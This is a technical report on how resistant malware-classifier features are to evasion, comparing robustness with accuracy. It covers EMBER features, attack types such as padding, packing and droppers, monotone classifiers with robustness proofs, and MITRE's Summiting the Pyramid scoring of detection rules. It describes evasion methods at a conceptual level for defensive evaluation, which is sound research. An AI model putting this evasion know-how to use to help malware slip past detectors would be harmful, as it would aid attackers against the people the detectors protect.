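# How well the features of malware classifiers resist attackers, compared with how accurate they are

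## Features, the ways attackers change them, and what accuracy leaves out

A malware classifier decides whether a file is malicious or benign by comparing measurements of that file with measurements of files that analysts have already labelled. Each measurement, such as the file's size or the name of a function that the program imports from Windows, is called a feature. A classifier's features together make up its feature set. Machine learning entered this field because the older method was not working well. That method matches files against signatures, which are byte patterns that analysts extract from known malware. Signatures take work to write, and malware authors can evade them by encrypting or repacking a program. Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Arms Race in Adversarial Malware Detection*, cite Kaspersky's count of 33.4 million unique malicious files for 2020.

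Researchers usually compare malware classifiers by their accuracy on files not used in training. This measures their performance on malware that hasn't been altered to evade them. In an evasion attack, the attacker changes a malicious file so that the classifier labels it benign but the malware still works. Some features are easy to change, such as file length, which anyone can increase. Others are so closely tied to what the malware does that changing them breaks it. A feature set can therefore be accurate but easy to evade, so its resistance to attack needs to be measured separately.

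### From file to verdict

Windows programs are stored on disk in the Portable Executable (PE) format. *EXE-Bench* (Ponte, Gibert and colleagues, 2026) describes its layout from front to back. The file starts with a DOS header, which keeps the format compatible with older systems. Two more headers hold the metadata that Windows needs to load the program, and a section table gives the location of each section. The sections contain the compiled code, data and resources. A file may also have extra bytes after the last section, called the overlay, which the Windows loader ignores.

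A feature extractor turns this file into numbers. EMBER, a widely used public method for doing this, dates from 2018, and *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) introduced its third version. The extractor records the file's size and entropy (how random its bytes look), a histogram of byte values, counts of text strings that match 76 patterns, the header fields, the properties of each section, the imported and exported functions, details of any digital signature, and the warnings that a parser raises when the file is malformed. A hash function turns names into numbers by assigning each name to a fixed position in the list. The result is a feature vector of 2,568 numbers, whatever the program's length.

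Joyce and colleagues feed these vectors to LightGBM, a library that builds decision trees in sequence, each new tree correcting the errors of the ones before it. Their model runs for 500 rounds, with 64 leaves to a tree, and outputs a score. Write z for the file, φ for feature extraction and g for the learned scoring function. Then

f(z) = g(φ(z)), and the verdict is "malicious" when f(z) ≥ τ.

Whoever runs the detector chooses the threshold τ. The verdict depends on the file z only through φ(z), so an attacker who changes the file without changing φ(z) doesn't change the verdict. The choice of features therefore determines which modifications can affect the verdict.

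Commercial products seldom rely on one classifier. In *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*, Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026) infer from vendors' disclosures that products usually check signatures and lists of known benign files first, then use a classifier that analyzes the file without running it, and then one that analyzes the program's behavior as it runs. In their own system, extracting EMBER features took about 0.26 seconds per file and emulating the program took about 8.1 seconds, which explains why designers try to classify most files in the early stages.

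The classifiers in such a chain use different families of features. A raw-byte model learns its own patterns from the file's bytes instead of using hand-made measurements. MalConv, a neural network that recurs throughout this literature, takes in up to two million bytes. Header data and metadata include sizes, timestamps and section properties. The imported functions roughly indicate which Windows functions the program may use. A control-flow graph represents the code as blocks of instructions joined by jumps, and building one requires disassembling the program. These are all static features, since an extractor can read them without running the file. Run-time features come from executing the program in a sandbox, an isolated test machine that logs function calls, network traffic and changes to the file system. EMBER uses mostly header data and imports, plus byte and string statistics.

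### What the scores measure

The counts below are invented, with 1,000 files in each row.

| Files | Flagged as malicious | Passed as benign |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Benign | 10 | 990 |
| Malicious, unmodified | 940 | 60 |
| The same malicious files after an attack | 705 | 295 |

The detection rate is the share of malicious files that the classifier flags, here 94%. The false positive rate is the share of benign files that it wrongly flags, here 1%. A detection rate means little without the false positive rate, because lowering τ raises both. According to its developers, the original EMBER model detected over 98.2% of malware at a false positive rate below 1%, and over 92.99% at a rate below 0.1%. F1 combines both kinds of error in one number. It is the harmonic mean of the detection rate and precision, the share of flagged files that are malicious (940 of 950). Here F1 is 2 × 940 / (2 × 940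 + 10 + 60), or about 0.96.

Unlike these figures, the attack success rate uses the third row. Of the 940 malware samples that the classifier caught before the attack, it labeled 235 as benign afterward, a success rate of 25%. This assumes that it still misses the 60 samples it had already missed. The false positive rate is unchanged because the attack did not modify the benign files.

Published figures are often calculated over different sets of files. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (Košťál and Jureček, 2026) reports evasion rates of 98.35% and 92.20% for two collections of modified malware against an EMBER classifier, but the classifier had detected only 42.1% and 73.4% of the respective source files before modification. The evasion rates include files that the classifier would have missed anyway, so they can't be compared with attack success rates, which exclude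 those files.

A good score on unmodified files can't substitute for the third row, because most files in a test set weren't written to evade the classifier being tested. Suppose malware in the training data tends to be small. A classifier that relies on file size will do well on a test set with the same tendency, even though an attacker can make the file larger at will. A second classifier might reach the same verdict on every test file using features that the attacker can't easily change. The two would have identical scores, but the first would be much easier to evade.

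In *EXE-Bench*, Ponte and colleagues trained 30 Windows detectors on the same data. MalConv and a tree model using EMBER features both reached an F1 of 0.99 on unmodified files. To measure robustness, they plotted the share of modified samples still flagged against the number of bytes the attack had inserted or replaced, then scaled the area under that curve to run from 0 to 1. The EMBER model scored 0.80 and MalConv 0.18. These are averages over attack sizes, so 0.18 does not mean that MalConv caught 18% of any particular attack. The gap was wider between two other detectors, which both had an F1 of 0.97 but scored 0.79 and 0.01 for robustness. The most accurate model was also the most robust here, so the two properties need not conflict, but a detector's robustness can't be inferred from its accuracy.

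Joyce and colleagues also tested their classifier on malware from the field, using 6,315 malicious files that every antivirus product on the scanning service VirusTotal had at first missed. The area under the classifier's precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect, was 0.9971 on the ordinary test set and 0.5722 on these files. Part of the drop occurred because malware made up half of the ordinary test set but only about 2% of the harder one, and this measure falls as malware becomes rarer. But the score was 0.8992 when the researchers tested 2,709 files from malware families absent from training against the same benign files, which made malware rarer still. Most of the drop therefore probably reflects how evasive the files are. The score doesn't show what made them evasive or whether the people who wrote them were trying to evade a classifier.

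### The attack types

Attackers have many ways to change a program, and most of those that matter for judging features fall under six headings.

- Padding appends bytes to the end of the file, where the loader ignores them. It disturbs raw-byte models, byte histograms and file size, and leaves imports, control flow and run-time behaviour alone.
- Packing compresses or encrypts the program and adds a small routine that restores it in memory at launch. It alters nearly every static feature and can hide the control-flow graph altogether; the restored program still shows its behaviour when it runs.
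- A dropper is an outer program that carries the malware inside it and releases it at run time. A static classifier then measures the headers, metadata and imports of the wrapper.
- Added benign code or data comes from legitimate programs, and the attacker inserts it into the malicious file. It shifts raw bytes, strings and section properties, and it also changes imports and the control-flow graph if the attacker adds working code with its dependencies.
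- Imitation of benign structure rearranges the program's internals to resemble legitimate software, and its main target is the control-flow graph.
- Sandbox avoidance means that the malware checks for signs of a test machine and delays or suppresses its malicious actions there. It touches run-time features only.

Padding and the insertion of benign content are additive attacks: they add material and remove nothing.

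No feature family on the list resists every attack. *Machine Learning (In) Security* (Ceschin, Gomes and colleagues, 2020) covers several combinations of feature and attack. Padding defeats raw-byte models such as MalConv, and a dropper defeats a LightGBM model that relies on file characteristics. Control-flow graphs resist padding but are vulnerable to imitation. A claim that a feature is robust therefore needs to specify the type of attack.

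### Changing vectors and changing files

A researcher who has only feature vectors can still simulate an attack, called a feature-space attack, by starting from the vector x of a malicious file and searching for a change δ that brings g(x + δ) below the threshold. This needs few resources and is sometimes the only experiment possible with public data. The EMBER releases, for example, contain vectors, labels and hashes but no programs, and the code that Joyce and colleagues supply for fetching the originals requires access to VirusTotal.

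However, x + δ may not correspond to any program. Lowering the count of imported functions takes one edit to a vector, but making the same change in the file removes functions that the malware calls, so it crashes. The general reason, as Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) explain in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, is that feature extraction has no inverse. Many files share a vector, some vectors belong to no file, and no procedure can turn the altered numbers back into a working program. An edit to a file also usually changes more than one feature. Inserting a block of benign code to gain one helpful feature brings in others, which they call side-effect features, and some of these may move the score against the attacker.

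A realisable attack, which Pierazzi and colleagues call a "problem-space attack", changes the actual file and keeps it working. They require anyone who proposes one to state four constraints. The first is which transformations the attacker can perform, for instance adding content but not removing it. The second is what behaviour must be preserved, which they check with a suite of tests because no general method can decide whether two programs behave alike. The third is that the modified file must look plausible to a person who inspects it, and the fourth is that it must withstand ordinary preprocessing, such as a tool that removes unused code.

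Feature-space results can overstate or understate what an attacker can do, so a classifier that survives feature-space attacks is not necessarily safe. The results overstate the attacker's reach when they include feature vectors that no real file could produce. But many experiments also cap how far the vector may move, and Pierazzi and colleagues argue that such a cap matters less for attacks on real files. An attacker who transplants a large piece of benign code may change a great many features in one step, with little extra effort.

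### What the attacker knows

Every robustness figure also depends on an assumed attacker. A white-box attacker has full access to the model and can compute which changes lower the score fastest, while a black-box attacker has only the model's outputs. The attacks in *EXE-Bench*, for example, were black-box and could query a target at most 500 times. Where querying is too slow, researchers use a transfer attack, in which they build the modified samples against a substitute model and then try them on the real one. Li and colleagues conclude from their survey that knowing the defender's feature set is critical to the success of transfer attacks, and they recommend keeping the feature set secret.

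Partial knowledge of a system can help an attacker a lot. In the compound-system experiments, Ponte and colleagues found that the signature stage of their standard pipeline stopped about 75% of attacks when the attacker did not know the signatures, and about 25% when the attacker did. They also note that transfer tests give an upper bound on robustness, because an attacker who optimised against the whole system would do at least as well. Where a second detector screens for tampered inputs, *Evaluating the robustness of adversarial defenses in malware detection systems* (2025) separates oblivious attackers, who try to fool only the malware detector and so are an easy test of a defence, from adaptive ones, who must also get past the screen.

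### Resistance in a given deployment

There are six attack types, several feature families and a range of attackers, so a single ranking of features by robustness requires a way to decide which attacks count. Ceschin and colleagues propose judging a feature's resistance to an attack by "the occurrence, prevalence, and impact of this type of attack" in the scenario at hand. Their example is appended data, which is a greater threat in a setting without integrity checks than in one that verifies each binary.

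The principle is sound, and I think most practitioners would call it obvious. But Ceschin and colleagues don't define any of the three words, and the first two mean nearly the same thing in ordinary use.

 

This report therefore uses its own definitions. Frequency, which replaces "occurrence", is the number of malicious samples of one attack type that reach a deployment in a given period. Prevalence is the share of the deployment's machines or intake channels where that attack type appears and can work. Impact is the loss caused by one undetected sample of that type. These three quantities, together with the classifier's detection rate for that attack type, give an estimate of expected loss.

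A hypothetical office network shows why frequency and prevalence need separate numbers. Of its 200 machines, 50 send unfamiliar files to a sandbox and 150 rely on a static scan. Half of the malicious samples that arrive may try to avoid sandboxes, which is a high frequency, but this can help the attacker on at most 50 machines, so its prevalence is at most 25%. If those 50 machines hold the payroll and customer records, the impact may still make sandbox evasion the most pressing attack type.

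Most field studies report only a sample share, the percentage of collected malware that shows a given technique. A high sample share for packing is evidence that malware authors favour packing. Only data from a particular company can show how many packed samples reach it, how many of its machines could run them, and what one of them would cost.

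## Proofs about features an attacker cannot turn to advantage

Changing a feature costs an attacker something, whether time, money or part of what makes the attack useful. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, put that cost into a formula. The attacker starts from an ideal version xᵃ, such as the spam message with the best sales pitch, and pays for every departure from it:

a(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ |xᵢ − xᵢᵃ|

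Here xᵢ is the value of feature i in the altered version, and aᵢ is the cost of changing that feature by one unit. The minimal adversarial cost is the lowest a(x) among all versions that the classifier labels benign. Two classifiers with the same accuracy can differ widely in this cost.

If the classifier adds up weighted features and each feature can take any value, the easiest attack changes only the feature with the highest ratio of weight to effort, |wᵢ|/aᵢ, where aᵢ is the effort needed to change the feature by one unit. A feature with weight 2 and effort 1 is a better target than one with weight 5 and effort 10. Twenty features that are hard to change therefore protect a classifier very little if it also gives weight to one that is easy to change.

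Lowd and Meek tried this on two spam filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. The attacker could choose from 23,000 dictionary words and saw only the filter's verdicts. Each word added or disguised counted as one change. The median evasion took 23 changes against a naive Bayes filter and 10 against a maximum-entropy filter. Both filters used the same features and wrongly flagged 10% of legitimate mail, but the maximum-entropy filter gave large weights to more of its features. The medians exclude runs in which the attacker never found a first word that affected the verdict (16.3% for naive Bayes and 27.6% for maximum entropy). The median number of queries was 261,000 against naive Bayes and 119,000 against maximum entropy.

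### Why distance is a poor measure of cost

Research on image classifiers usually caps the size of a change instead of measuring how hard it is to make, because an altered photograph must still look right to a person. One common cap, the L∞ norm, limits the largest change to any single feature. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) point out in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* that modified malware only has to keep working, which it can do after very large changes. Yet Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018) note in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* that altering even one arbitrary byte of an executable will most likely change what it does or stop it from running.

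Lowd and Meek's formula allows a different cost for each feature, but it assigns the same cost to raising a feature as to lowering it. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) gives each direction its own cost. An expert grades each cost as negligible, low, medium or high, considering the money involved, any loss of malicious function and the suspicion the change would arouse. The grades set how far an attacker can move feature j, from xʲ − lⱼ to xʲ + hⱼ, with a narrower range for a higher cost.

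The training algorithm uses these ranges as it builds each decision tree. For each possible threshold, it finds the samples that an attacker could push across and assigns each to whichever side makes the split worse. It then chooses the split with the best worst-case result. In an example with six samples, the ordinary split classifies all six correctly, but an attacker can move two of them across it, reducing accuracy to 66.6%. A different split misclassifies one sample, but an attacker cannot move any samples across it, so its accuracy is 83.3% with or without an attack.

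Chen and colleagues tested the method on 25 features of spam links posted on Twitter. The evasion cost below is a weighted sum of the changes to features, which are scaled from 0 to 1. Changes with negligible cost have a weight of 1, low-cost changes 2 and medium-cost changes 4. The attacker can't make high-cost changes.

| Training method | Accuracy | False positive rate | Average evasion cost |
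| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 99.38% | 0.89% | 0.010 |
| Same cap on every feature, 0.03 | 96.59% | 5.49% | 0.080 |
| Same cap on every feature, 0.10 | 91.89% | 11.96% | 0.156 |
| Separate costs, most costly to evade in its group | 96.54% | 4.09% | 0.106 |
| Separate costs, a more accurate model | 97.82% | 2.65% | 0.104 |

Their main result, a 10.6-fold increase in evasion cost, compares the fourth row with the first. The uniform cap of 0.10 raised the evasion cost even more, but it wrongly flagged almost 12% of benign items. The advantage of separate costs is therefore a better trade-off between robustness and false positives. The researchers chose the units of cost, so a 10.6-fold increase doesn't mean that a spammer would spend 10.6 times as much money.

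### Features that only go up

Some features are very easy for an attacker to increase but very hard to decrease. A malware author can easily import functions that the program never uses, but removing an import the program needs means finding another way to do the same job. For features like these, it is possible to prove that a detector resists changes of any size.

Gimenez and colleagues start by ordering programs. Let M be the set of transformations available to the attacker, and write P ≤ᴹ P′ if some sequence of them turns program P into program P′. Many pairs of programs have no order, because neither can become the other. With φ for feature extraction, g for the scoring function and τ for the threshold, a detector is robust against M if, whenever P ≤ᴹ P′,

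g(φ(P)) ≥ τ implies g(φ(P′)) ≥ τ.

In other words, the attacker can't turn a detected program into an undetected one. Two conditions together guarantee this:

- The features are monotone, meaning that P ≤ᴹ P′ implies φ(P) ≤ φ(P′) for every feature.
- The classifier is monotone, meaning that u ≤ v implies g(u) ≤ g(v).

If the detector flags P and the attacker turns it into P′, no feature value decreases, so the score doesn't decrease either. Therefore τ ≤ g(φ(P)) ≤ g(φ(P′)), and the detector still flags P′. This holds no matter how many transformations the attacker applies or how much the attacker knows about the model.

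Suppose a linear classifier flags files that score above a threshold of 2, and a malicious file scores 5. If the attacker adds four features with a weight of −1 each, the score falls to 1 and the classifier labels the file benign. If all weights are non-negative, adding features can't lower the score. Fleshman and colleagues enforce this by resetting every negative weight to zero after each training step. Features typical of benign files end up with weights near zero, though they still help to set the threshold during training.

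The features must also be monotone, a condition that is easier to overlook. Suppose one byte value makes up 200 of a file's 1,000 bytes, or 20%. If the attacker appends 3,000 other bytes, its share drops to 200 of 4,000, or 5%, although its count is still 200. Because padding can lower the share, a monotone classifier that uses it has no guarantee. Gimenez and colleagues advise against such features, which include EMBER's histograms.

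Raw bytes are also a problem. Fleshman and colleagues applied non-negative weights to the raw-byte network MalConv and reported that evasion through added content fell to almost 0%. But *Mal2GCN* (Kargarnovin, Sadeghzadeh and Jalili, 2021) cites other studies in which appended bytes still defeated the constrained network. A likely reason is that byte values are codes rather than quantities. MalConv converts each one into eight learned real numbers, so adding bytes to a file doesn't simply raise its features as the proof requires.

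The definition of robustness also explains why these detectors tend to be less accurate. A robust detector that flags a program P must also flag everything the attacker could make from P. Suppose a monotone classifier that looks only at imports flags a small malicious program with three of them. It must then flag every file that has the same three imports, including a large legitimate application with hundreds of others. It can avoid that false positive only by letting the malicious program through. *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions* (Kouzemtchenko, 2018) starts with strictly non-negative weights and then relaxes the restriction to recover accuracy. The proof no longer applies once the attacker can add a feature that lowers the score, even if the classifier still does well in tests.

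### Interchangeable calls and the converse

An attacker can also replace one feature with another. In Gimenez and colleagues' example, a program can call either CreateFile or CreateFileEx to do the same job. Each replacement lowers one count by 1 and raises the other by 1, so the separate counts aren't monotone, but their sum is. If a program has three calls to CreateFile and none to CreateFileEx, replacing one call changes the counts to two and one, and the total stays at three.

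Gimenez and colleagues' system, ERDALT, learns such combinations from examples of attacks. Each example changes the feature vector by some δ, and ERDALT trains a linear layer L so that L(δ) has no negative entries. It then passes L's output to a monotone network. If an attacker combines several transformations, the total change is δ₁ + … + δₙ. Because L is linear, its output changes by L(δ₁) + … + L(δₙ), which also has no negative entries.

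This proof requires a finite list of possible changes, all known during training. The researchers justify that by assuming that a transformation has the same effect on the features of every file. Byte shares violate this assumption, since appending 3,000 bytes cuts the 20% share in the earlier example by 15 percentage points but would cut the same share in a million-byte file by less than a tenth of a point. Real training data also won't contain every possible change, and Gimenez and colleagues call ERDALT only "empirically" robust.

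They also argue the converse, that any robust detector can be rewritten as a monotone classifier on suitably processed features. The proof in effect uses the detector's own score as the new feature, but it has a gap, because it assumes that the attacker can't lower the score. The definition of robustness requires only that the attacker can't change the verdict. Suppose the threshold is 5 and an attacker can lower a file's score from 9 to 6 but no further. The detector still meets the definition of robustness, but its score isn't monotone.

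Using the detector's verdict as the new feature, with 1 for malicious and 0 for benign, closes the gap, because an attacker can't change a robust detector's verdict from 1 to 0. The converse is then correct but not very informative, since building the feature requires already having a robust detector. It does show that limiting the search to monotone designs excludes no robust detector, provided that the features can be reprocessed freely.

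### Forty features against EMBER

Gimenez and colleagues hand-picked 40 features that an attacker without the malware's source code would find hard to change. Some are signs of tampering, such as a modified DOS stub (the small legacy program at the start of a Windows file) or a removed signature. Others are quantities that are hard to reduce automatically, including the number of sections, the total entropy of a section and the number of statically imported functions. The researchers compared this set with EMBER's much larger feature set.

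They trained on 12,000 malicious files from 120 families and 12,000 benign files, then tested on 55,000 malicious files from 550 families and 4,611 benign ones. To measure robustness, they took 200 malicious files that the model had detected and ran eight attacks on each, for up to 60 seconds per attack. The attacks, all realisable and black-box, came from the public toolkit secml-malware. The robustness figures below are the share of these files that the model still detected under each of the eight attacks. (The paper's definition describes the opposite share, but its discussion shows that higher is better.) AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is the probability that a random malicious file scores higher than a random benign one, so random guessing would give 50%.

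| Model | AUC: 40 features | AUC: EMBER | Robustness: 40 features | Robustness: EMBER |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neural network | 89.9% | 91.6% | 100% | 82.0% |
| Monotone neural network | 69.0% | 87.4% | 100% | 71.5% |
| Random forest | 94.6% | 96.2% | 98.5% | 81.0% |
| Nearest neighbours | 83.7% | 88.6% | 93.5% | 0% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 92.3% | 97.5% | 99.0% | 75.0% |
| Monotone gradient-boosted trees | 76.2% | 92.7% | 100% | 73.5% |

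Switching from EMBER to the 40 features made every model more robust. The random forest lost 1.6 points of AUC and gained 17.5 points of robustness, and Gimenez and colleagues consider it the best compromise. With the EMBER features, both monotone models were less robust than their ordinary versions, though for the trees the difference was only three files out of 200.

On the 40 features, both monotone models resisted all eight attacks, as expected from the proof. The ordinary neural network also resisted them all, and its AUC was 20.9 points higher than that of its monotone version. The choice of features therefore accounts for nearly all of the resistance to these attacks. The monotone models' advantage is that their resistance extends to any other attack that meets the proof's conditions, while the ordinary network's result covers only the attacks tested. Even when none of 200 samples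 evades detection, the true evasion rate could be about 1.5%.

The researchers also tried to make EMBER models more robust using 1,033 examples of modified malware. One method kept only the features whose values never decreased in those examples. A random forest trained on those features had an AUC of 95.2% and resisted every attack, slightly better on both measures than the random forest with hand-chosen features. Adversarial training, which adds the modified files to the training data, gave the random forest an AUC of 97.6%, and models trained this way resisted about 95% of attacks. ERDALT reached 93.0% AUC and 96.0% robustness. Without its linear layer, those figures fell to 87.4% and 71.5%.

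These results probably overstate how well all the defences work. Gimenez and colleagues designed the 40 features with modified malware in mind, and the other methods learned from examples of it. None was tested against a kind of attack its designers hadn't anticipated. AUC also averages over all false positive rates, including many too high for any antivirus product, so it doesn't show how much malware each model would catch at a false positive rate of 1%.

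### The earlier detector and its loss in detection

Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, did report results near that rate. Their data covered 1.1 million programs submitted to VirusTotal between 2011 and 2014, with about 200,000 features, mostly yes-or-no facts about imports and behaviour in a sandbox. They assessed whether an attacker could change each of 13 categories of features with little effort and without risking the malware's function. They kept eight categories, with about 100,000 features.

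The researchers removed features that an attacker could switch both on and off, such as header metadata, the IP addresses that the program contacts, and the names of mutexes, which some malware uses to avoid infecting the same machine twice. An attacker can easily load a library at run time instead of importing it statically, so the researchers merged the two into one feature per library. They also merged the separate features for each packing tool, because switching packers is easy but giving up packing has drawbacks. Both changes follow the same logic as adding up CreateFile and CreateFileEx, seven years earlier. The researchers also replaced counts of file operations with a series of yes-or-no features, such as whether the program opened at least 32 files.

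For each of five dates, the researchers trained on scans from before that date and tested on the 40,000 scans that followed. On average, the monotone classifier detected 61.9% of malware at a false positive rate of 1.0%, while an ordinary classifier with all the features detected 74.6% at 0.9%. The gap averaged about 13 points but varied from about 8 in July 2013 to about 20 in June 2014. Incer and colleagues didn't attack either classifier, so their case for the monotone one rests on the proof and on their judgement of what attackers can do with little effort.

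The guarantee also doesn't cover new malware that the classifier fails to detect in the first place. The monotone model trained on data up to March 2013 detected 57.05% of malware initially and 44.29% in the files from June 2014, while its false positive rate rose from 1.02% to 4.57%.

### Where the guarantee stops

The proof covers only the transformations in M, and several of the main attack types are hard to include. Packing and droppers, for example, can hide a program's imports from a static extractor, which lowers a count that the 40-feature set relies on. Fleshman and colleagues exclude packing from their guarantee and leave it to run-time analysis, where monotone classifiers can also work. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* (2018) applies one to logs of a running program, so extra activity can't make the program look benign, though the classifier loses some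 accuracy on complete logs. But sandbox avoidance removes events from the log, and the proof doesn't cover removal.

Even within M, the assumptions can be wrong. Incer and colleagues treat imports as impossible to remove, but they acknowledge that a malware author could probably get the same function another way, so their real claim is that this would take more effort. Fleshman and colleagues defend their guarantee on similar grounds. They argue that adding content is easy and currently works, so a defence that stops it forces attackers to use a harder method. That seems right to me, but it reduces a proof of robustness to an estimate of how much effort an attack takes.

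The other limitation is that benign evidence can count in a file's favour only if the attacker can't add it. Incer and colleagues, for instance, treat the absence of a trusted signature as suspicious, since attackers can easily remove a signature but can hardly obtain one. Microsoft began using monotone models in its Defender antivirus service in late 2018, after reading that research, but has them ignore signatures. It gives the example of LockerGoga, ransomware that carried a signature from a trusted authority.

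A second classifier can recover some of the lost detection. Incer and colleagues combined their monotone classifier with an ordinary one and flagged a file if either did. At a false positive rate of about 1%, the pair detected 73% of malware, almost as much as the ordinary classifier alone. The monotone classifier detected 56% of all malware, and the guarantee still covers those files, but an attacker might be able to disguise the other 17%.

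This works because the ordinary classifier can't override the monotone one. If the system averaged the two scores instead, an attacker could add benign content to lower the ordinary score and pull the average below the threshold. Microsoft also runs monotone models alongside ordinary ones, and says that on an average of 200,000 devices a month, one of its monotone models blocks malware that nothing else catches. It uses another learned model to combine their outputs, but doesn't say whether that model can override a monotone classifier's detection.

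## Expert scoring of how hard a signal is to change

Some defences in the previous section, including those of Chen and colleagues and Incer and colleagues, relied on people's judgement of how hard a feature is to change. Security teams make similar judgements when they write detection rules, which are queries that search a computer's logs for signs of an attack. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, publishes a method called Summiting the Pyramid for scoring these rules.

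### From a pyramid to a grid

The name refers to the Pyramid of Pain, David Bianco's diagram of how hard it is for attackers to change different kinds of evidence. File hashes, IP addresses and domain names are at the bottom because attackers can replace them with almost no effort. Tools are higher, and the attackers' ways of working are at the top. A rule that matches a file's hash fails as soon as one byte of the file changes, whereas a rule that matches the underlying behaviour works until the attacker finds another way to do the same thing.

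MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense turned the pyramid into five levels. It merged the lowest layers into one, then split tools into those the attacker brings and those already on the target's systems, which the attacker controls less. It also split behaviour by whether a technique always or only sometimes involves it. A technique is an entry in ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attacker behaviour. Creating a scheduled task in Windows is one example. The level names below come from the Center's *Summiting the Pyramid v3.0.0* (2025).

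| Level | Name | What an attacker must do to avoid the signal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | Core to sub-technique or technique | Give up the technique |
| 4 | Core to some implementations of it | Perform the technique in a substantially different way |
| 3 | Core to pre-existing tools or inside boundary | Avoid or alter a tool that the target already has |
| 2 | Core to adversary-brought tool or outside boundary | Modify or replace the attacker's own tool |
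| 1 | Ephemeral values | Change a value, such as a hash or file name |

A second axis describes where the log data comes from. Windows has several layers, and a program can sometimes skip an upper layer by calling a lower one directly, in which case a log collected at the upper layer misses the activity. The grid therefore has three columns, from easiest to hardest for the attacker to evade: application (A), user-mode (U) and kernel-mode (K). The kernel is the core of the operating system. A score such as 2U combines the row and the column. A rule at 2K is harder to evade than one at 2U or 1K, but the grid doesn't rank 2U against 1K.

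Version 2.0 of *Summiting the Pyramid* added a separate grid for network traffic, with one column for message contents and another for headers. Adams, Daszczyszak and Luke (2024) rank headers higher because attackers can obfuscate the contents.

### Combining signals, and the ADFind rule

Most rules use more than one signal. If R(A) is the level of signal A, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Combining Observables* gives these formulas:

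- R(A AND B) = min(R(A), R(B)), because a rule that requires both signals fails when the attacker removes either one.
- R(A OR B) = max(R(A), R(B)), because the attacker has to remove both.

The one exception is that two level 4 signals joined by OR count as level 5 if together they cover every possible way of performing the technique.

MITRE's main example is a rule for detecting ADFind, a tool that looks up information in Active Directory, the directory of users and computers on a Windows network. The rule fires when the log entry for a new process has the file name adfind.exe and a command line containing one of five terms that the tool uses, such as "trustdmp".

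The Center for Threat-Informed Defense places the command-line terms at level 2, since an attacker would have to modify the tool's source code to change them. The file name is at level 1, because anyone can rename a file. The rule requires both, so it gets the lower level, 1. Renaming the file is enough to keep the rule from firing, even if the command line contains all five terms. The rule's field names suggest that it uses logs from Sysmon, a Microsoft monitoring tool. The Center treats Sysmon's record of new processes as user-mode data, so the full score is 1U.

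To improve the rule, the Center replaces the file name with the original file name stored inside the program. An attacker can change that name only by recompiling the program or editing its bytes, so both conditions are now at level 2 and the rule scores 2U. The gain is modest because editing a few bytes also takes little work. Deleting the file-name condition would also raise the rule to level 2, but the five terms might then match harmless programs. An extra AND condition can reduce false alarms, but it also gives the attacker another way to evade the rule.

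Neither version can score above level 2 while it depends on one tool. Adams and colleagues recommend starting instead from a "spanning set", a set of signals that appears however an attacker performs the technique. The rule writer then picks the spanning set most specific to malicious activity and adds exclusions for known harmless cases.

### Exclusions need a different question

Attackers can evade a rule that excludes harmless activity if they can imitate that activity. The Center's general formula gives NOT A the same level as A, which can be badly wrong because avoiding a signal and imitating it are different tasks. Chen and colleagues addressed this problem by setting separate difficulty scores for raising and lowering a feature.

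Suppose a rule ignores one trusted program, identified by its hash. A hash is a level 1 signal because attackers can easily change the hash of their own file. But to exploit the exclusion, they would need a malicious file with the same hash as the trusted program, which is practically impossible with a modern hash function. The formula still puts the exclusion, and therefore the whole rule, at level 1.

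The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's step-by-step guide, *How to Score Resistance to Adversary Evasion Over Time*, handles exclusions more sensibly. Its example is a rule for Cobalt Strike, a commercial tool for simulated attacks that real attackers also use. The rule matches the names of certain pipes, which are channels programs use to exchange data, and excludes some pipes that Windows needs. The scorers base the exclusion's level on how easily an attacker could manipulate the excluded values, and put it at level 3. The suspicious pipe names are at level 1, so the rule as a whole is still at level 1.

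The scorers first leaned towards level 2 for the suspicious names, then noticed that the names weren't built into Cobalt Strike and that an attacker could easily change them. They also started with the user-mode column, then found that Sysmon records pipes through a component that runs in the kernel. Their final score for the rule was 1K.

That last correction casts some doubt on the ADFind score. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Definitions* links Sysmon's record of new processes to PsSetCreateProcessNotifyRoutine, which is also a kernel mechanism. The ADFind rule arguably belongs in column K too, by the scorers' reasoning about pipes.

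### Coverage, robustness and precision in the 2026 version

Security teams often summarise their defences as a chart of ATT&CK techniques, coloured green wherever at least one rule carries the technique's label. *Beyond the Heatmap* (Feffer, 2026) describes a new version of Summiting the Pyramid that measures how much of each technique the rules can detect. The new version divides a technique into implementations, which are ways of performing it that differ in behaviour. For example, an attacker can create a scheduled task through PowerShell or by editing the Windows Registry directly. If a team's rules detect two of a technique's eight known implementations, the implementation coverage is 2/8.

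The number of implementations a rule detects can distinguish between rules at the same level. For example, one level 4 rule might detect two of the eight implementations and another might detect seven. The number also helps check level 5 scores, since a signal that the technique requires should appear in all eight.

But attackers may use one implementation far more than the others, so rules with 2/8 coverage may detect more or less than a quarter of attacks. The denominator depends on MITRE's catalogue, which the project built by having a language model break down ATT&CK entries and a public collection of attack tests. If someone discovers a ninth implementation that the rules miss, coverage falls to 2/9 even though the rules haven't changed.

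The new version scores robustness and precision separately. Robustness is how hard a signal is to evade, and precision is how well it distinguishes malicious from harmless activity. A file hash has high precision and low robustness. A signal that every scheduled task produces may be robust but imprecise, because administrators create scheduled tasks too.

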